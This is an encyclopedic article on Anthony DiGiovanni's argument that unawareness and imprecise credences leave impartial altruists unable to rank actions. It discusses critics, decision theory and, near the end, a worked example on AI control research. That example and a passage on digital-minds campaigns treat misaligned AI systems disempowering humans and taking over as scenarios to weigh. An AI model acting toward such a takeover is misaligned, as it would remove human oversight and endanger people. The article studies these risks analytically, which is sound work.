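# Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that unawareness leaves impartial altruists without guidance

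## Unawareness, cluelessness and the argument in outline

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many are impartial altruists, who value outcomes by their effects on every being that matters morally, however distant in space or time. Anthony DiGiovanni is sympathetic to that view but argues that nobody can base a choice on it. He holds that people understand the possible consequences of their actions too coarsely to say that any action is better than any other when every consequence counts. His conclusion applies to buying malaria nets, preventing human extinction, and doing nothing.

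DiGiovanni is Research Lead at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI. According to CLR's *Team* page, he leads its research on safe Pareto improvements, which are, roughly, changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off. He makes the argument in his own name (his forum profile reads "All opinions my own"), and it applies to CLR's work as much as to anyone else's.

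The argument appeared in stages, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two background posts came first, *Winning isn't enough* in November 2024, with Jesse Clifton as first author, and *Should you go with your best guess?* in January 2025. The four core posts followed from June 2025 under the title *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. The third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is dated 2 June. In July 2025 DiGiovanni published a *Resource guide* that paired common objections with his answers, partly because people had misread him by taking "clueless" in a different sense. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, posted on 29 October 2025, addressed how to decide despite cluelessness. On 19 June 2026 he restated the argument as three premises in *Cluelessness*, to invite criticism around the time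 of an essay competition on the subject.

### Weighing possible worlds

Altruists who compare two programs, A and B, usually do it by expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an example that DiGiovanni uses. There are two possible worlds, X and Y, and Y is three times as likely as X. In X, program B saves two more lives than A. In Y, program A saves one more life than B. So X has probability 1/4, Y has probability 3/4, and

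EV(A) − EV(B) = 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 1 = 1/4.

A is better by a quarter of a life. The person choosing can make this comparison without knowing which world is the real one, but she needs to know what each program would achieve in each world.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a main priority or the main one, uses the same arithmetic with much bigger numbers. The best-known case for it is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper supposes a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives per century. That chance alone makes the expected number of future lives 100 trillion, so a tiny change in the odds of survival can outweigh almost anything that happens this century. The paper estimates that a billion dollars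 could cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss) by at least 0.001 percent in absolute terms. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on the paper's main estimate of the future population, or a hundred lives on its most restricted estimate.

### Coarse hypotheses and the catch-all

All of this assumes that the possible outcomes have values. For an impartial altruist, these outcomes are possible worlds, each a complete way things could go, including how well every sentient being fares. Nobody can think about worlds in that detail, so people think in hypotheses, each of which groups together a great many worlds. DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" for two ways these hypotheses fall short.

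Some hypotheses are too coarse to fix a value for all the worlds they cover. "Humans settle other star systems", for example, includes worlds full of flourishing and worlds full of misery. Other worlds fall under no hypothesis that the person has thought of, and these make up the catch-all. A past planner who had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, might have favored building superintelligent AI faster so that it could prevent other catastrophes. Considering the alignment problem might have reversed that judgment, but it was in the planner's catch-all. DiGiovanni takes the distinction from L. A. Paul and John Quiggin, who in 2018 called the two conditions coarse awareness and restricted awareness.

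The boundary between coarse awareness and ordinary misjudgment is not sharp. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a written question session on the forum, Ben West asked for clear cases where a newly discovered consideration had reversed the verdict on an intervention. DiGiovanni gave the example of campaigns against eating beef. People may switch to smaller animals, such as chickens, and many more of those die for the same amount of meat. West answered that he had known about this problem since his first years in the movement, so anyone who got it wrong had misestimated a known risk. DiGiovanni replied that many such people were only coarsely aware of the risk, because they had heard of it but had no detailed picture of how it would come about, and that they arguably gave it too little weight for that reason. This is a fair use of his definition, but it makes the definition broad,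 since many ordinary forecasting errors would then count as unawareness.

Unawareness poses a problem beyond ordinary uncertainty. If world X in the example of programs A and B is replaced with the hypothesis "humans settle other star systems", the altruist's values no longer supply the −2. To get a number, she has to average over the worlds inside the hypothesis. She hasn't spelled those worlds out, so she needs a further model of what they are like. Choosing that model is a separate step, and DiGiovanni asks what justifies the choice.

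A common reply is to cite coherence theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. DiGiovanni answers that behaving as if one had a utility function differs from using one's altruistic values to put a number on each vague hypothesis and acting on the total, a procedure the theorems don't recommend.

### The case for treating unawareness as uncertainty

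Greaves and MacAskill had already considered unawareness in 2021. They illustrated the worry with would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the value of science and might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. If people today are in a similar position, perhaps they should stop using expected value for questions about the far future.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives three reasons to keep using expected value analysis despite unawareness. First, Greaves and MacAskill argue that using a coarse model is like lacking a piece of evidence. Splitting a hypothesis more finely might change the expected values, but so might learning a new fact, and it is still rational to act on the information one has. Second, one can add a single state to the model, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and treat it like any other state.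 Third, the best course of action may be one nobody has thought of, but that is no reason to distrust a comparison of the known options. They grant that unawareness can affect which probabilities and values are reasonable, but deny that it calls for a different kind of analysis, and they consider their own figures reasonable with unawareness taken into account.

DiGiovanni disputes the first two points. Someone who lacks a fact can still describe the worlds she is uncertain about and say how good each would be, as in the comparison of A and B. But a coarse hypothesis gives her nothing definite to trade off, and naming the catch-all doesn't give it a value. (The philosopher Joe Roussos raised that difficulty in a 2021 talk, the only earlier treatment of unawareness in the cluelessness literature that DiGiovanni credits.) He can accept the third point, because his argument is about the unknown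 outcomes of familiar options.

I̶n̶ practice the two sides are closer than this makes them look.

Greaves and MacAskill agree that unawareness bears on which numbers are reasonable, and DiGiovanni agrees that one can always write a number down. They disagree about whether there is any reason to prefer one number to others that would reverse the verdict. The point about possible worlds can't settle this by itself, because nobody surveys complete worlds before choosing a present for a friend or treating a headache, and DiGiovanni accepts that such choices can be justified. In replies to his critics in 2026, he said the difference is one of degree, since imprecision affects both kinds of choice but is severe enough in the impartial case to make the comparison arbitrary. His answer to Greaves and MacAskill therefore depends on how severe unawareness is, which he has to argue separately.

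### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness here means having no justified verdict on which of two actions has the better total consequences. Unawareness is one possible cause. Philosophers were discussing cluelessness long before DiGiovanni wrote. In *Cluelessness* (2016), which shares its title with DiGiovanni's restatement, Greaves distinguished a simple form from a complex one.

Simple cluelessness arises even in a choice as trivial as whether to go shopping today. The choice can alter who meets whom, and so which people are born for centuries. These effects may be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect them to favor going than staying home. James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects undermine any appeal to the overall good. Greaves replied that in these cases one may treat the unpredictable effects as balancing out in expectation and decide based on the foreseeable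 ones.

In the complex form, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For instance, a charity that saves children's lives may change the size of later populations, and one can argue that this helps or that it harms. This case lacks the symmetry that resolved the shopper's.

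Andreas Mogensen developed the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for mosquito nets, which save lives cheaply, and Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children. Effective altruists regard the first as plainly the better use of money. Mogensen argued that if the indirect, long-run effects of a donation matter most, and the evidence about them is too thin to support exact probabilities, a donor who cares about the total effect may be unable to say the nets are better. He used ranges of probabilities and a cautious rule for choosing with them.

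DiGiovanni finds this argument compelling, but his own starts from a different problem. Mogensen's donor has trouble assigning probabilities to far-future events, whereas DiGiovanni's altruist hasn't conceived of many of those events in enough detail to assign them probabilities at all. DiGiovanni regards unawareness as a major source of complex cluelessness but distinguishes the two, because a reader might agree that unawareness calls for more than standard expected value reasoning but deny that it leaves anyone clueless.

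### The three premises

The 2026 restatement introduces the term "c-prefer". To c-prefer action A to action B is to prefer A because of an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences. Someone who picks A because she promised to, or because it helps her sister, prefers A but doesn't c-prefer it.

Under DiGiovanni's normative premise, a c-preference for action A over action B is justified only if one in some sense expects that an idealized version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value. Looking good by some rule of thumb isn't enough. One critic objected that an idealized self might predict a coin toss almost perfectly, while we rightly stay at 50 percent. But the premise concerns what we expect the idealized self to conclude, which we can judge without knowing its actual conclusion. If, for every x,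 there is exactly as much reason to think that it would assign a value of x as −x, then one should expect zero. The premise also allows rough and informal weighing. In the *AMA*, DiGiovanni added that the idealized self could combine the consequences by some method other than expected value.

According to the conceptual premise, if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting the idealized value of A to be higher than, lower than, or equal to B's, and the two are therefore incomparable. The premise has two parts because there are two ways to resist it. DiGiovanni denies that we should give actions exact expected values, and he denies that, without them, we should always force a comparison by going with our best guess.

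His empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, whether we build a formal model or rely on informal judgment. It follows that nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

The practical implications depend on which premise fails. Someone who rejects the normative premise, and thinks we may set aside the consequences we are clueless about, should arguably turn to causes with near-term benefits. Someone who accepts it but believes in best guesses ought to look for whatever does best after counting every available consideration, however strange. A third reader might accept both the normative premise and the case against best guesses, but hold that the third premise does not apply to a few cautious options, such as saving money until the situation is clearer. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni says he feels "relatively confused" about the normative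 premise and the case against best guesses, and he expects criticism of these two to be most useful.

### What the conclusion leaves open

DiGiovanni allows that there are real reasons in favor of altruistic work. He says only that the balance of reasons for and against it is indeterminate, not that the work does harm. The balance is also indeterminate for staying at home, so he isn't recommending inaction either.

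DiGiovanni does not claim that the unknown effects cancel out. He distinguishes incomparable options from equally good ones by testing whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If A and B were exactly equal, adding 0.1 to A would make A better. But suppose A's value minus B's could be anything from −1 to 2, with no reason to pick one figure in that range. Adding 0.1 to A shifts the range to between −0.9 and 2.1, which still doesn't determine which option is better.

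Compassion, concern for loved ones, and rules against dishonesty can still guide a choice when total consequences can't. DiGiovanni also grants that the argument has no force against people who, on principle, give weight only to near-term effects. But it does apply to any outlook that gives real moral weight to very distant consequences, even if that outlook isn't perfectly impartial.

Asked in the *AMA* whether a better theory of how movements shape technology would help, DiGiovanni said that enough information and modeling could in principle end our cluelessness, though the bar seems very high to him. He guessed that people are getting slightly better at judging long-term outcomes, mainly because rapid AI progress puts them in a better position to reason about what will govern the far future. He thought sufficiently advanced AI might end our cluelessness, unless some relevant facts, such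 as those about worlds causally cut off from ours, can never be known.

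## Imprecise credences and the case against acting on a best guess

DiGiovanni's conceptual premise depends on the view that a person can be unable to say which of two things is more likely and still not think them equally likely. He defended this view before the posts on unawareness, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, without assuming anything about the far future.

DiGiovanni uses "credence" to mean the weight a person gives a possibility because of how plausible she finds it, which she then uses to decide what to do. He distinguishes credences from betting odds, because taking a bet is already a decision, and from the probabilities an observer could attribute to her based on her choices.

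### The pause example

His main example, which his colleague Nicolas Macé wrote, concerns someone who wonders whether working for a pause in AI development would lower existential risk. A pause might let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, when the leading models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for research on them to help much. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate in the meantime and make later progress more sudden. Careful developers might obey the pause while reckless ones carried on. After a lot of thought, she finds neither case stronger, but they don't seem equally strong to her either. If someone forced her to guess, she would say a pause lowers the risk, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

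DiGiovanni describes her state of mind with a set of probability distributions, called a representor. Each distribution is one way of weighing the considerations. In the example, the probability that a pause would on balance lower existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65 across the set. Because 0.65 is further from one half than 0.45 is, she would need more evidence to conclude that a pause probably backfires than to conclude that it probably helps. The range is not a margin of error around a true figure, or a prediction of where she would end up with more thought.

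An appendix to the post, mostly by Jesse Clifton, shows that imprecise credences give up little of the usual theory. It starts from comparisons such as "rain is more likely than snow" and sets out rules they should obey. The comparisons should be transitive, and they should never rank anything below the impossible or above the certain. If neither B nor C can occur together with A, then "A or B" should be more likely than "A or C" exactly when B is more likely than C. If we also assume completeness, the rule that any two events can be compared, and a technical continuity condition, a single probability distribution represents all the comparisons. If we drop completeness but add a further coherence condition, a set of distributions represents them, and A is at least as likely as B when every distribution in the set makes A at least as probable as B.

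To get from beliefs to choices, DiGiovanni starts with maximality, the rule that one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the representor. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that a pause is worth 100 units if it helps and −100 if it backfires. If p is the probability that it helps, then

EV(pause) = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

which runs from −10 to 30. Doing nothing is worth 0, so neither option is better.

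Two options can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second plan combines the same pause with a safety grant that adds 5 units whether or not the pause helps. Its expected value runs from −5 to 35, which mostly overlaps with the pause's range of −10 to 30. Yet the second plan is 5 units better under every distribution, so maximality favors it. To show that two options are incomparable, DiGiovanni therefore has to show that the difference in their expected value is positive under some distributions and negative under others.

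### Why slightly better evidence doesn't settle it

Suppose the person in the example gives some weight to the opinions of the people who signed an open letter calling for a pause, and the number of signatures grows from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. If she had thought help and harm exactly equally likely, the new signatures would tip her toward the pause. With her imprecise credence, they might move the range from 0.45–0.65 to 0.46–0.66, which still includes 0.5. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it distinguishes incomparability from indifference. She hasn't ignored the signatures, since every distribution in her representor has shifted. But the evidence would have to lift all of them above 0.5 to tip her toward the pause. DiGiovanni adds that she would have been just as clueless if she had first seen the letter with 40,000 names, and it is hard to see why the order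 should matter.

This makes some research less valuable than it looks. If the effect of a pause depends on several features of AI development, and she can only learn about some of them, her range may still include 0.5 after she studies those. Research can also do harm, because her findings might inspire a worse kind of pause or antagonize people at AI companies who would have supported safety work.

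The pause example is a close call, though. The bottom of the range is only 0.05 below the threshold, so a moderately good argument could settle it, and DiGiovanni says he isn't confident that beliefs about this question should be imprecise enough to affect the choice. His general conclusion depends on much wider ranges, which he defends by pointing to how little anyone understands the far future.

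### Averaging the distributions

DiGiovanni objects to averaging the distributions and acting on the result. The midpoint of the range is 0.55, which would give the pause an expected value of 10. But he argues that each distribution stands for a way of weighing the evidence, and the decision-maker has already found that she can't rank those ways. He asks where she would get the weights that an average needs.

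One answer is to weight everything equally. DiGiovanni argues against this with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1, and we know nothing else about it. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 depends on which quantity we spread probability evenly over. Using side length gives 1/2. Using face area gives 1/4, because a cube with a side of 1/2 has a face area of 1/4. Using volume gives 1/8. Nothing in the description of the factory favors one of these over the others.

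The same thing can happen with the pause, because her range came from a rough model and she could average the model's inputs instead of its output. Suppose a pause helps only if two independent conditions hold, each with the same unknown chance q, so that p = q². If p ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, q ranges from about 0.67 to 0.81. Squaring the midpoint of q gives about 0.545 instead of 0.55, which still favors the pause. But if p ranged from 0.2 to 0.85, its midpoint would be 0.525, which favors the pause, while squaring the midpoint of q would give about 0.47, which counts against it. So the cube factory is a weak objection to averaging when the range is narrow and mostly on one side of 0.5, but a much stronger one when the range is wide.

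She could also take the weights from intuition, perhaps because 0.45 seems more plausible to her than 0.65. DiGiovanni accepts that this hunch is evidence she should update on, but he denies that it yields exact weights, since her hunches about the weights are likely to conflict just as the original considerations did. Intuition can also be systematically wrong. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that undergraduates forecast worse than "dart-throwing chimps", and studies of overconfidence about the stock market. He argues that we don't know how to weigh the reasons for trusting intuitions against the reasons for distrusting them, not that intuitions are worse than chance overall.

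DiGiovanni's objection to using midpoints has support from Elga, an opponent of imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga considers someone whose credence in a claim runs from 10 to 80 percent and who bets according to the midpoint. If a ticket pays $100 when the claim is true, she must value it at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it is also too thin to justify that exact price.

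The ends of the range are open to a similar objection, since nothing obviously favors 0.45 over 0.42. DiGiovanni grants this. He says that people's credences are vague and that any formal model of them will have some arbitrary edges, but that a range at least avoids being more precise than the evidence supports. This is a good reply when the range extends well to both sides of the threshold. It is weaker in his own example, where he allows that it may be unclear whether 0.45, 0.42 or even 0.5 belongs in the range. If so, it is also unclear whether the pause is incomparable with doing nothing or simply better. He points out that someone with a precise credence faces a cutoff too, at 0.5. But when her credence is close to 0.5, she thinks the options are about equally good, whereas here the pause might be worth as much as 30.

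### Having to choose anyway

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects that people have to act whether or not they name a probability, and that every action is a kind of bet. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that choosing an option doesn't show that someone has ranked the options by their total consequences. If the pause and its alternative are incomparable in that respect, she can decide on other grounds, such as a duty to oppose atrocities that are happening now. She can also spend more time working out how to decide.

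This does show that we can't infer from her choosing the pause that she believes it is better. But it doesn't help someone who cares only about the impartial good and will have to choose without a reason. She may still follow her forced guess, because maximality permits both options. DiGiovanni denies only that the guess gives her an impartial reason to support the pause.

### Whether good performance can decide the matter

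Many defenders of precise credences say that having them leads to better decisions. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that good performance alone isn't enough to choose a theory of rationality, because each way of defining good performance either rules out very little or relies on further assumptions.

Performing well might mean never following a strategy that is certain to leave you worse off than another would. This is a weak test because, as with the coherence theorems, you can pass it without calculating with probabilities or even holding the beliefs that your behavior would fit. Performing well might instead mean doing well in the long run, and some methods provably approach the best possible performance after enough trials. But nobody observes the total consequences of an action, and we may not get a second trial after some mistakes with advanced AI. A third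 idea is to use whatever has worked before. This makes sense only if success now depends on similar mechanisms, and justifying every belief about those mechanisms by past success would lead to a regress. Finally, people sometimes reject a decision rule because its recommendations seem obviously wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this amounts to giving up on judging actions by their consequences.

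They conclude that theories of rationality have to rest partly on principles that people accept on reflection, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The principle they favor most is to suspend judgment when the others don't settle what to believe.

The argument removes one reason for having precise credences but gives no reason for having imprecise ones. A Bayesian, who represents beliefs by probabilities and updates them on evidence, can instead start from the principle that prior probabilities exist to represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can spread her probability over all the possible biases, and this seems to describe her ignorance well enough. DiGiovanni responds by asking for the number in a harder case, such as the chance that a superintelligence a thousand years from now will have values close to those of people alive today, and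 why that number represents the person's knowledge better than any other. They disagree about whether a prior needs that kind of defense, and DiGiovanni gives someone who thinks it doesn't little reason to change her mind.

### Money pumps and Elga's two bets

The test of avoiding sure losses still matters, because some philosophers think that people with incomparable options fail it. Suppose she has a plan for a pause with a small bonus attached. She finds it incomparable with doing nothing, so she may swap it for doing nothing. Doing nothing is also incomparable with the pause without the bonus, so she may swap again and end up with that, which is certainly worse than what she started with. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such cases, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

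DiGiovanni answers that nothing forces her to make the second swap. She can foresee where it leads and refuse, without acting against any of her preferences. He and Clifton mention a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which she picks a plan that her imprecise credences permit and avoids sure losses. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article from a 2023 training program in AI alignment, presents theorems against the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must follow dominated strategies. Gustafsson's argument also needs decision-tree separability, the principle that the right choice at any point depends only on what lies ahead and not on how one got there. DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise.

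Elga shows that rejecting the principle can permit an irrational pair of choices. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. With a precise probability p of rain, you would never refuse both, because bet A has positive expected value when p is below 60 percent and bet B does when p is above 40 percent. But if your credence in rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent, maximality permits you to refuse A and then refuse B.

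A natural response is to plan ahead, so that refusing A commits you to accepting B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation where she is offered B after refusing A with one where B is the only bet she ever gets. Her beliefs about the rain and the payoffs still open to her are the same in both. Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to take B in the first situation but free to refuse it in the second.

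Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also holds that Elga hasn't made his case. Since Sally knows about both bets, she can compare four plans (A, B, both, neither) before the first bet and rule out "neither". Once she has refused A, however, she has to keep to her plan and take B, even though refusing it would leave her no worse off than someone who was only ever offered B and refused it. DiGiovanni has to accept that earlier choices can matter in this way. This is a real drawback, but many people who believe in keeping to a plan already accept it.

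Even if Elga is right, his argument gives impartial altruists limited guidance, because he says the same evidence may permit several precise credences. One altruist could put the chance that a pause helps at 0.48 and another at 0.6, and both could be rational while acting in opposite ways. DiGiovanni could still ask why either altruist should trust her ranking of the options.

### The record of forecasters

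Gregory Lewis, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to forecasters' track record instead of coherence. Skilled forecasters put precise probabilities on murky political questions and do better than chance. He argues that if this justifies trusting their guesses about geopolitics, it should also justify some trust in similar guesses about which actions do more good.

DiGiovanni's first reply is that an imprecise forecast is not a random one, so the fact that precise forecasts beat chance doesn't show that they beat imprecise ones. He grants that forecasters might lose information by giving very wide ranges in areas where they do well. His other replies concern how far forecasters' track record extends. Tetlock, whose research made such forecasters famous, found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. And a decision about the far future depends on many estimates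 at once, so modest imprecision in each can build up. For instance, if an outcome requires five independent steps, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its probability lies anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.08.

These points show that the record doesn't establish precise credences about the far future, though such credences may still carry some information. DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that beliefs about how well forecasting skill transfers to new areas should arguably be highly imprecise too. This will persuade only people who already accept imprecise credences. Lewis could reply that the skill probably transfers a little and put a number on it. Lewis does concede that suspending judgment seems rational if someone's uncertainty really is a set of conflicting distributions, with no indication of which are more plausible. He and DiGiovanni therefore differ mainly over whether people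 ever lack any such indication.

### Precision as an ideal

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks a sufficiently enlightened agent would maximize expected value with precise probabilities. He considers whether humans should imitate such an agent a separate and messy empirical question. He suspects that acting on best estimates usually does better than using ranges of probabilities. He also worries that any range wide enough to include every plausible view would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and leave people unable to act.

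The worry about paralysis rests partly on a misreading of DiGiovanni, who doesn't favor inaction over action. He also holds that credence ranges are narrow for everyday questions, where people understand the mechanisms and have plenty of feedback. He argues that even if an unlimited reasoner would have precise credences, this wouldn't tell people with limited minds which credences to have.

The appendix to *Should you go with your best guess?* questions whether even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have precise credences. She would need starting probabilities for whole theories of physics. If she weighted the theories equally, she would face the same problem as in the cube example, where the answer depends on how the possibilities are described. Simplicity isn't exact enough to replace equal weighting, because there may be no fact about whether a theory with 17 kinds of particle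 and four forces is simpler than one with more particles and three forces. Solomonoff induction, a formal method that favors hypotheses with short computer programs, gives different answers depending on the programming language, and in a strange enough language "all emeralds will turn blue tomorrow" is simpler than "emeralds will stay green".

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude only that principles we would endorse on reflection may well fail to pick out a single starting point. Greenblatt mentions "reasonably compelling arguments" for his ideal but doesn't set them out in the exchange. Neither side has shown what an ideal reasoner would believe, but DiGiovanni doesn't need to, because his case concerns people with our evidence and abilities.

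### Deferring to a better-informed self

DiGiovanni has answered the objection about deference least fully. It seems reasonable to defer to someone who shares your values and knows everything you know and more. DiGiovanni attributes the claim that incomparability violates deference principles like this one to Caspar Hare (2010) and to a 2025 paper by Christian Tarsney and co-authors.

A version of Hare's case shows the difficulty. Take two incomparable options, A and B. A fair coin decides which goes into the left box and which into the right, and you don't see how it lands. Someone then adds a small bonus of 1 unit to the left box. If A and B have expected values a and b under a given distribution in your representor, the left box is worth (a + b)/2 + 1 and the right box is worth (a + b)/2. The left box is better by 1 under every distribution, so under maximality you should take it. But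 if you looked inside first, you would find either A with the bonus against B, or B with the bonus against A. The options would be incomparable in both cases, because the bonus is too small to make either one better under every distribution. So you prefer the left box now, while knowing that you would have no preference if you saw what was inside, however the coin landed.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the left box in cases like this, which requires anyone who keeps incomparability to give up the deference principle. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related conflict to argue against incomparability itself. They show that, under plausible background assumptions, two principles can't both hold if some values are incomparable. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at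 least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. But their result concerns the values of outcomes, and DiGiovanni's incomparability can arise from credences alone, so the result doesn't apply to his view without further argument.

He replies that these principles can't justify preferring A or B, because they don't show which has the better expected consequences, or why. This is true, but the conflict remains, and the reply is weaker for him than it would be for others. His own normative premise makes an idealized self the standard for impartial preferences, so he needs to explain why the preference for the left box is acceptable when a self who had merely seen the coin would not share it.

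## Why the total effect of AI safety work is held to be indeterminate

The pause was a close call that a moderately good argument could have settled. DiGiovanni's empirical premise is that nothing we know could settle how the total effects of any two actions compare, because we understand the far future much less well. In his restatement, he adds that the premise isn't purely empirical, because how wide the facts about our situation should make our ranges is partly a matter of judgment.

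### Why everyday choices escape the problem

Someone about to eat a sandwich hasn't imagined every way it could kill her, but DiGiovanni gives two reasons why she can eat it anyway. First, she understands food and digestion well enough to predict that the sandwich is safe, and Occam's razor counts against a hidden mechanism that would make it deadly. Second, people have a long record of success with everyday problems, where surprises tend to be small and rarely reverse their conclusions. Her estimates are a little imprecise, but not enough to change whether she should eat the sandwich.

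An altruist who counts every sentient being has neither advantage. The outcome depends on how superintelligent AI develops, what civilizations do after they settle space, and perhaps what happens in other universes, and nobody has observed any of this. DiGiovanni doesn't think looking only at the next ten years helps much. If AI speeds up technology enough to fix the long-term course of civilization within a decade, that decade could hold as many unfamiliar developments as a century normally would, and foreseeing them would be as hard for us as foreseeing the year 2000 was for someone in 1900.

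### Discoveries that reversed a verdict

DiGiovanni sees a record of reversals rather than success. People who first warned about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found AI companies. Faster technological progress has mostly been good for humans, but it looks bad if it mainly leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. Altruists have also kept finding larger groups of beings to worry about. Many started with global poverty, then noticed that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings may outnumber everyone alive now. DiGiovanni infers that altruists will probably make more such discoveries.

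Ben West disputed this record in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas in 2011, and West remembers someone telling him in 2015 that an early AI safety institute did more harm than good for this reason. West also thinks surprises have become rarer, because at effective altruism conferences he mostly hears more precise versions of what people discussed in 2016. He grants that the movement may just be bad at looking for them. Another participant, mal_graham, thought the movement was too young to be a good place to look and suggested gunpowder as an example, which alchemists discovered while seeking eternal life. West replied that research on how long the effects of historical events last generally finds weaker effects than one might imagine.

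West used "clear reversal" to mean that people were confident of one verdict and then became confident of the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks this standard is too strict. Even a very uncertain estimate's move from positive to negative is some evidence that the first verdict depended on an arbitrary allowance for the unknown. But a Bayesian whose estimate is barely above zero, with a wide spread around it, should also expect it to change sign as she learns more. So these reversals are good evidence against confidence but much weaker evidence that the comparison is indeterminate.

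### Biased samples and coarse categories

DiGiovanni's more direct argument, in the third core post, has two parts. The first concerns how hypotheses come to our attention. In his example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may be sentient) realizes that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. She should lower her estimate of the campaign's value, but she also has to decide what this discovery implies about the catch-all, the hypotheses she hasn't thought of. To update properly, she would need to estimate how likely she was to think of this hypothesis given each possible makeup of the catch-all, and she has almost no basis for doing so.

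Her sample is also likely to be biased. People who like to act may notice more reasons to act, and anxious people may notice more dangers. Chance conversations and the interests of a movement's founders also affect what its members think about. Suppose she knows of seven considerations in favor of the campaign and three against, all equally weighty. If favorable considerations are twice as likely to occur to her as unfavorable ones, the full set has about 3.5 in favor for every three against, and still supports the campaign. If they are three times as likely, the full set has about 2.3 in favor for every three against, and counts against the campaign. She doesn't know the size or even the direction of her bias.

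Dividing all possible futures into categories that leave nothing out wouldn't let her avoid the catch-all. The number of categories doubles with each yes-or-no question, so ten questions already produce 1,024, and each category still contains very different worlds. In one category, it is hard to tell which AI systems are sentient, most people want tight control over them, and misaligned systems cooperate more with those who treat them well. The campaign might then prevent atrocities against AI systems and promote cooperation, or it might weaken the controls that keep people safe. The category doesn't determine which effect is larger, so she needs more specific scenarios, and she will fail to think of some of those too.

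DiGiovanni represents this with unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV). Suppose the hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over" has two rough versions, one where the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one where it leaves humans 1 percent of it. If the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, the hypothesis is worth 0.2 under a distribution that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.8 under one that reverses the weights. A strategy's UEV is the set of its expected values under all such distributions, and DiGiovanni compares strategies by maximality. Even when the probabilities of the broad hypotheses are exact, imprecision about what is inside them is enough to make two strategies incomparable.

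### The AI control example

His worked example is research on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing disasters even if their goals are bad. He assumes that the future will settle into one of four courses, and that the research changes only how likely each is:

- Rogue: AI systems that have disempowered humans fix their own values in place and colonize space.
- Benevolent: relatively kind humans fix their values in place and colonize space.
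- Malevolent: relatively cruel humans do so.
- Other: everything else, including wars that prevent colonization and colonization by aliens.

The net effect is the change in each probability times the value of that future, added up. The four changes must sum to zero. In DiGiovanni's first calculation, control research makes Rogue 2 percentage points less likely, and the four products are

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

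If the Benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs, and in each, changing one assumption reverses the sign. Every cell below is a change in probability times a value.

| Assumption | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future worth 2.0 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
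| Benevolent future worth 0.2 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
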